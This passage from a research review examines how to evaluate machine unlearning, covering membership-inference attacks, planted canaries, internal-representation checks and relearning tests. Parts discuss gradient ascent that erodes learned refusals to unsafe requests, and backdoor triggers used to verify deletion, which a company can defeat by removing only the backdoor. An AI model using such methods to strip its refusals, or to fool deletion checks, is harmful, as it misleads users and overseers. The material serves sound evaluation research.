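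The table shows how far the log-probability of a refusal fell after one pass of gradient ascent. A larger number means more forgetting, and a negative one means refusals became more likely.

| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
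| Qwen 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

In every row, the model forgot least when it had just learned the refusals. The same was true in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method that Yu and colleagues tested. They mention one exception, but their published scores include two, both for SimNPO on Qwen models.

If this pattern applied to the birthdays, they should have been slow to unlearn, so recency alone is a poor explanation of why they were easy to remove. The experiments don't directly conflict, though, because Yu and colleagues measured how fast a general habit of refusing became less likely, while Deeb and Roger measured whether particular facts came back. Yu and colleagues also used only methods that ignore the retain set. All four of their training stages were fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether pretrained knowledge is harder to remove.

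They prove that, with such methods, the order of training can make it impossible to match a retrained model. In a linear model, gradient ascent pushes the weights away from the values that fit the forget set, and each step multiplies their distance from those values. Suppose two models trained on the same data in different orders differ by 0.01 in one such weight, and each step increases that weight's distance from the fitted value by 10%. The gap between the models also grows by 10% per step, so after 50 steps it is about 1.17, and they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

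Training order also affected how far unlearning spread in language models. For each of 40 unsafe requests, Yu and colleagues taught a model a refusal and two wordings of an answer, then made it unlearn one of the wordings. The other wording also became less likely in only two of the six training orders. An evaluator who always plants an item last and unlearns it immediately tests only one possible training history.

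The timing of planted text in training also affects how much there is to remove. In the Hubble experiments, Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that a model did not retain planted text that appeared only in the first quarter of pretraining. When the same text appeared only in the last quarter, the model retained more of it than when the copies were spread throughout.

Forgetting through later training can also be mistaken for successful unlearning. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a fine-tuned model may lose its new facts through catastrophic forgetting, whatever the unlearning method was designed to do. An evaluator can check for this by training a copy of the model on unrelated text for the same number of steps. If the copy forgets the planted facts just as well, the test doesn't show that the unlearning method removes them any better than further training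 does.

### Repetition and supporting facts

Real facts may also be harder to remove because models see them more often. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small language models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. One group of biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest, in varied wording. The researchers then applied unlearning to questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer.

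The smallest model's score on those questions fell below 20% for both the frequent and the rare biographies. But when the researchers asked it to complete a partial biography, its score was about 20 points higher for the frequent group. The model had stopped answering questions about facts that it could still supply when completing a biography. Larger models kept more of this ability. When the researchers instead trained the models to answer "I don't know", completion scores stayed above 98% for both groups.

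The models learned these invented facts in pretraining, so being invented did not by itself make the facts easy to erase. But the models were tiny by current standards and were trained on 100 passes through the data, so even the less frequent biographies appeared about 100 times. In Yu and colleagues' training, each TOFU question appeared only four times.

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern with real facts in OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data. They counted how often a country and its capital, or a book and its author, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. The typical frequent pair appeared at least 100 times as often as the typical rare one. For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot the rare facts more thoroughly. On true-or-false questions about frequent facts, the model's score never fell below 99% of the original. Frequent facts also tend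 to have more related facts around them, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

Some of the recovery could come from those related facts. Wei, Niu and colleagues found that a model could often infer a deleted fact from related ones. It can't do this with a random birthday, which has no connection to anything else it knows. Deeb and Roger chose facts that were independent of one another, but they may still be related to other facts in the pretraining data. For example, a model that has lost the date of Juan Carlos's accession may still know that Franco died in 1975 and that the king succeeded him.

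If isolation were the main explanation, though, the years of events should have been easier to remove than general exam knowledge, which has many more connections, but all three sets of pretraining facts had recovery rates of at least 88%. The available tests change several things at once, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from isolation, repetition or fine-tuning.

### Erasing the marker and keeping the data

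If the private trigger of a verification backdoor still works after a company reports a deletion, the user has good evidence that the company kept the data or their influence. But the trigger could stop working either because the company deleted everything or because it removed only the backdoor.

Suppose a user contributes 1,000 pictures and puts the trigger on 100 of them. The company could use a filter to find those 100 and retrain without them, and the new model would pass the user's test even though it was trained on the other 900. The company may not need to find all 100, because methods such as Potion can disable a simple patch from only a few examples. A patch is convenient for verification because the model learns it easily, but most backdoor defenses also work best against patches.

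A dishonest company can defeat the backdoor test deliberately. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) reports that a model retrained without direct use of the marked data could pass the test even when the retraining was designed to deceive the verifier. An honest company could also break the test by accident, because ordinary defenses used during training may remove the backdoor, as *TruVRF* (2024) notes. The user should therefore confirm that the trigger works before requesting deletion, because if it already fails, its failure afterwards isn't evidence that the data was removed.

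### When a planted item is a fair stand-in

A planted item is a fair substitute for the real target when the model learns both in much the same way. If a company fine-tunes a model on customer records and a customer then asks for theirs to be deleted, invented records added in the same round of fine-tuning are a good test. The company should also add invented records that the model is meant to keep, so that undoing all the fine-tuning doesn't count as success.

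To test the removal of knowledge from pretraining, the evaluator needs to plant the item during pretraining and let ordinary training continue afterwards. The Hubble models allow such a test without another expensive training run. Running Deeb and Roger's test on the invented biographies in the Hubble models would help show whether Deeb and Roger's birthdays were easy to remove because they were invented or because the model learned them by fine-tuning.

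A planted item should also resemble the real target in its number of copies and their wording. Wei, Godbole and colleagues also trained a smaller and a larger model on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. When prompted with only a person's name, the larger model recalled personal details better after training on many paraphrases than a same-sized model trained on equally many exact copies. Models also memorized occupations, email addresses and identification codes to different degrees, so a random code is a poor substitute for other personal details.

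A planted item can also make removal look harder than it is. Emails with planted rare area codes leaked more than random emails, and some poison is harder to remove than ordinary data, so failure on such an item doesn't prove that a method would fail on a typical record. An evaluator can check whether a planted test makes removal look easier or harder by applying several methods to planted and ordinary targets in the same model, with the same amount of tuning. If the methods rank in the same order on both, the planted test can help the evaluator choose between them even if it overstates how much each one removes.

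## Which measurements make a failed removal look successful?

A failed removal can look successful if the evaluator averages results over the whole forget set, checks only the model's outputs, or never retrains the model to see whether the removed material returns. Choosing settings with information that a real developer wouldn't have also makes a method look better than it is. These errors can be large even when the target stays the same. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran two membership attacks on the same forgotten photographs after SCRUB had unlearned them. With both attacks set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen photographs, the basic attack flagged 1% of the forgotten ones, which is no better than guessing, while the stronger attack flagged 10.9%.

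### Averages hide the most exposed records

Suppose a company unlearns 1,000 records. The model still fully reveals ten of them and nothing about the other 990. An evaluator mixes all 1,000 with 1,000 records the model never trained on and runs a membership attack. The attack identifies the ten and guesses on the rest, so it correctly classifies 505 of the unlearned records and 500 of the unseen ones. Its accuracy is 50.25%, which most evaluators would accept as successful removal.

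A stricter measure is the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. The evaluator sets the attack to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the unseen records (one record here), then measures the share of forgotten records it flags. The attack flags the ten exposed records and about one other, a rate of 1.1%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The ten records hardly affect the average accuracy, but they account for nearly all of the true positive rate.

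Even the true positive rate falls if the evaluator adds safe records. With 100,000 forgotten records and the same ten exposed, it would be 0.11%, although the ten people are no safer. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) makes this point about methods that try to stop a model from revealing its training data in the first place. It describes a deliberately useless defense that reveals whether one particular person is in the data, and nothing about anyone else, yet passes the usual tests on a large enough dataset.

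Exposure varied widely between pictures in a test of 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the attack identified 4% of training pictures overall, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed one. The most exposed pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

Few evaluators can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues recommend planting canaries that imitate the most exposed examples. Their test with 500 randomly mislabeled pictures needed only 64 models and gave a result close to that of the most exposed picture. Testing the 500 most exposed real pictures gave only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

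The canaries have to suit the method under test. Mislabelled pictures are poor canaries for a model that learns most of its features without labels, and for one such model, unusual pictures from another dataset worked much better. The choice of examples can also change how methods rank. One defense, which trains its final model on synthetic pictures, ranked among the most private of the five tested when the researchers averaged over random pictures. When they used mislabelled canaries, the attack identified 72.2% of them, and the defense ranked second-least private.

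### One threshold for every example

Basic membership attacks apply the same rule to every example. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on an ordinary picture that it has unlearned, and would have had a loss of 0.2 if it had never trained on it. For an unusual picture, the two losses are 1.5 and 3.0. An attack that flags every loss below a single threshold will get at least one of these four cases wrong, whatever the threshold. An attack that uses a threshold of 0.15 for the ordinary picture and 2.25 for the unusual one will get all four right.

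In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) adapted LiRA into an attack of this kind, called U-LiRA. For each example, U-LiRA compares stand-in models that never trained on the example with ones that trained on it and then unlearned it. They trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and had each network unlearn 40 different forget sets of 200 pictures, all from one class.

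Before unlearning, the basic attack and U-LiRA were both more than 78% accurate. After SCRUB or sparse fine-tuning, the basic attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the basic attack, so where the basic attack was 55% accurate, U-LiRA would be 60% to 65% accurate. Even these figures are biased in favor of the unlearning methods, because the researchers discarded runs in which a method failed by its own criteria.

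Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a developer who only wants to choose between methods might need only the attack that takes less compute. The reversal that Aerni and colleagues found doesn't contradict this, since they changed the examples as well as the attacks.

Naderloui and colleagues separated the two changes. They used LiRA to find highly memorized pictures in CIFAR-10, mixed them with pictures that were hard to attack, and unlearned the mixture with SCRUB. They measured leakage on the memorized pictures alone, using both U-LiRA and their own attack, RULI. The table shows the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over ten runs.

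| Attack | Random pictures from one class | Memorized pictures, unlearned with safe ones |
|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | 1.13% | 8.6% |
| RULI | 1.7% | 11.8% |

Changing the pictures affected the results far more than changing the attack did. Not every method fails a harder test, since sparse fine-tuning had rates between 0.5% and 1.6% on the same four tests.

Memorized pictures were also harder to protect when SCRUB had to unlearn safe pictures along with them. In single runs, the attack's AUC on the memorized pictures was 57% when they were the whole forget set and about 74% when they were half of it. The researchers suspect that averaging each update over a batch makes the correction for the memorized pictures too small. If so, a forget set of only difficult examples can be an easier test than a mixed one.

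The true positive rates from their single runs are less reliable because, with about 200 unseen pictures, a 1% false positive rate allows only two errors, so a few pictures can change the result noticeably.

A weak result from a strong attack doesn't prove that removal worked. U-LiRA, one such attack, assumes that a model's confidence in an example follows a normal distribution across training runs. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case where this assumption was false. U-LiRA was about 58% accurate on it, while a version without the assumption was nearly 80% accurate.

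### The same accuracy from a different model

Two models can be equally accurate on a forgotten picture but differ greatly in how strongly they favor the correct label. Suppose an evaluator trains many models and scores each one on this, with a score above zero meaning a correct answer. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 2 for retrained models and 6 for unlearned models. The retrained models are right 97.7% of the time and the unlearned ones nearly always, so their accuracies differ by only about two percentage points.

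Comparing the whole distributions shows how different the models are. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference, is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²),

which is 8 here and would be zero for a perfect match. Someone who guessed "unlearned" whenever the number was above 4 would be right 97.7% of the time. The measure that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used to test gradient ascent makes this kind of comparison, but it needs 100 models of each kind.

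Naderloui and colleagues give a guesser one answer at a time. The guesser must say whether it is an unlearned model's answer on a forgotten picture or a retrained model's answer on a picture it never trained on. For sparse fine-tuning, guesses based on RULI were right 81.1% of the time. Sparse fine-tuning had seemed to protect privacy well, with an attack accuracy of only 54.4%.

The results differ because the privacy attack compares forgotten pictures with unseen ones in the same unlearned model. If unlearning changes the model's outputs for both in the same way, the attack can't tell them apart, even if the model is far from a retrained one. A developer who only needs to hide who was in the data could accept this, but one who has promised to match retraining could not.

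Averages can also hide lost accuracy on retained data. In one CIFAR-10 test, a model unlearned with sparse fine-tuning had 57.5% accuracy on the forget set, close to the retrained model's 59.5%, and 94.8% on the retain set. But on highly memorized pictures that it should have kept, its accuracy was only 45.1%, while the retrained model's was 96.2%. SCRUB had 97.6% accuracy on the retain set overall but 70.1% on pictures of this kind.

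People who never asked for deletion can also lose privacy. Hayes and colleagues ran the U-LiRA attack on retained images before and after unlearning with NegGrad+. The attack worked better after unlearning on nearly 70% of them, perhaps because NegGrad+ trains on the retain set again. An evaluator who attacks only the forget set would miss this privacy loss.

### Outputs and internal representations

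A model that never outputs a removed label may still represent the removed pictures much as it did before. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed one class from CIFAR-10 and compared each unlearned network with ten retrained ones. Like Kim and colleagues, they scored how similar the networks' internal representations were, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Accuracy on the removed class | Membership score | Similarity to retrained models on the removed class |
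|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 98.65% | 81.1% | 0.580 |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 26.3% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 40.2% | 0.517 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0% | 4.9% | 0.603 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 4.2% | 0.087 |

All three unlearning methods reach the correct accuracy, but by this measure SCRUB and Amnesiac are further from a retrained model than the untouched model is. Chance differences between training runs don't explain the gap, since pairs of retrained models had average scores of roughly 0.78 to 0.84.

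Yong and colleagues conclude that tests of outputs overestimate success. That is true of accuracy, but their membership scores already show part of the problem. They treat a lower membership score as better, although the retrained model scores 26.3%. Compared with that model, SCRUB scores too high and the other two methods score too low, which gives reason to doubt all three without looking inside the models.

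For random subsets, the evidence of internal traces is much weaker. Cosma and Finke measure how closely an unlearned model and a retrained model agree in their internal representations of each forgotten record. They then subtract the median agreement on retained records, so a negative gap means the forgotten records match less well. For the four methods in their main tests on tabular data, the average gaps were between −0.0008 and −0.0047, on a scale where perfect agreement is 1.

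These gaps depend heavily on details of the measurement. When the researchers subtracted the mean instead of the median, only three of the 12 results remained statistically significant and five changed sign. When they trained the models on small batches, as most developers do, the gap became positive for three of the four methods. They attribute this to differences in batch order between the models, which interfere with the comparison.

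On the study's other measure, unlearning created a trace where there was none. A score of 0.50 means that forgotten records blend in with retained ones. Random pictures from three image datasets scored about 0.50 in an untouched 18-layer network, but between 0.03 and 0.16 after NegGrad+ and between 0.11 and 0.37 after SCRUB. Both methods had pushed the pictures unusually far from the rest of the data.

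Another way to look for hidden information is to refit only the model's last layer. In experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues on handwritten digits, one method reduced accuracy on a removed digit to zero. Refitting the last layer on all the digits raised it to 97.7%, about the same as the original model's accuracy after the same refit. The remaining layers can therefore still distinguish the digit, but this ability may not come from having trained on it, because a network trained on only the other nine digits may also have learned the strokes and curves needed to recognize the tenth. Checking this requires applying the same refit to a model retrained without the digit.

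### Testing again after further training

Further training can reveal information that a model no longer shows. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, had an 18-layer network unlearn 500 atypical airplane pictures from CIFAR-10. Several methods brought accuracy on these pictures down to around 50%, the same as for a model retrained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on the retain set alone. The unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed at 50%.

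The retrained model received the same extra training, so the retained pictures can't have taught the unlearned models the missing labels. The information must have survived unlearning. Deeb and Roger retrained their model on some of the forgotten facts, but here the models saw none of the forgotten pictures again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models, which can recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on separate, harmless text.

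Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearning methods resisted recovery better when they moved the model's weights further from the original's. The backdoors that Min and colleagues restored after apparently successful repairs followed much the same pattern.

The test requires access to the weights and the retained data, which ordinary users of a company's model don't have. The company has both, and if it continues training on the same data for unrelated reasons, it could undo a removal without anyone attacking the model.

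A model's recovery of a removed class means little unless it is compared with that of a model retrained without the class. Yong and colleagues trained their models on five pictures of the removed class and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on new pictures of it. Seven of the ten models that had never seen the class reached 90%, in 44 to 48 passes. After Selective Synaptic Dampening, models needed only 25 to 35 passes and stayed more accurate on the other classes, which suggests that some information about the removed class had survived.

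SCRUB's models recovered accuracy on the removed class in four or five passes, but their accuracy on the retained classes fell to zero. They had presumably learned to give the removed label to every input, so the speed of recovery is weak evidence of how much information about that class survived removal. An evaluator therefore needs to report accuracy on the retained classes alongside the speed of recovery.

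### Settings and runs chosen with hindsight

Reporting the best of many runs makes a method look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 equally good settings, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best result will look about 2.2 points better than the method's true performance. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the settings on one forget set and report results on another. For backdoors, the second test should also use a different trigger.

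The choice of when to stop unlearning can matter even more. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones, a third of which were random strings. They then unlearned the random strings by fine-tuning. The attack was much less accurate after two passes, but by the tenth it was as accurate as before unlearning, because the model now assigned the strings a lower probability than strings it had not been trained on. An evaluator who reported only the second pass would describe a success that a developer might not know how to reproduce.

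Dropping each string from unlearning once its probability had fallen to the level expected for an unseen string didn't solve the problem. The probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling, probably because unlearning the remaining strings made the model assign low probability to any random string. The attack was still more than 75% accurate when unlearning ended.

Testing on a single forget set can also mislead. Cosma and Finke repeated their main tests with five randomly drawn forget sets from each dataset. For sets of 10 to 12 records, the standard deviation of their blending score was as high as 0.112, large enough that one draw could look like leftover memorization and another like excessive removal. With at least 1,000 records, the standard deviation was at most 0.015. Evaluators can measure this chance variation by repeating the draws, and can find how much of a result is due to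 unlearning by also scoring an untouched model, as with random subsets.

### Which errors depend on the target

Weak attacks and settings chosen with hindsight can mislead an evaluator whatever the target. Averaging results across examples is most misleading for random subsets, because most of their members are safe and the average hides the few that are exposed. This is less of a problem with canaries that are all equally unusual, since they are all about equally exposed.

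Checking only a model's outputs is riskiest when a method can pass by suppressing one answer, such as the label of a removed class or the response to a trigger. It is less risky when the target is a random subset, which has no single answer to suppress. Naderloui and colleagues excluded whole-class removal from their membership tests because an attacker could recognize the forgotten pictures by their class alone.

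Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned and retrained models behave alike on typical examples, so fine-tuning on the retain set reveals little about those examples. Fine-tuning is also a poor test when the developer has found only part of the poison, because the model may relearn a backdoor from the missed examples. An experimenter who planted the poison can avoid this by fine-tuning only on clean data.

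### Are the stricter tests worth the trouble?

The main objection to per-example attacks is that they take too much compute. For 1,200 target pictures, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much compute as training one stand-in model, compared with 36 times for RULI, which uses each stand-in for many pictures. Even 36 training runs would be too many for pretraining a large language model. The PaLM 2 experiment was feasible because the stand-ins needed only fine-tuning on a small dataset. For larger tests, an evaluator could use planted noise, as Pawelczyk and colleagues did. This method needs only one training run, but it measures the removal of the noise rather than of ordinary records.

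The objection to internal tests is that a trace may not matter if nobody can use it. That may be true of the tiny differences Cosma and Finke found in tabular models, but they argue that the risk is greater when a company gives customers access to internal representations, for example through a search service.

The difference between a model and a retrained one also doesn't measure how much information remains. Amnesiac had the lowest similarity score of the three methods in the table, yet its models never relearned the removed class within the time Yong and colleagues allowed. A method can make a model very different from a retrained one by damaging how it represents the forgotten data, which may leave little to recover. Internal tests are therefore more useful for finding models that need a relearning test than for deciding whether a removal has failed.
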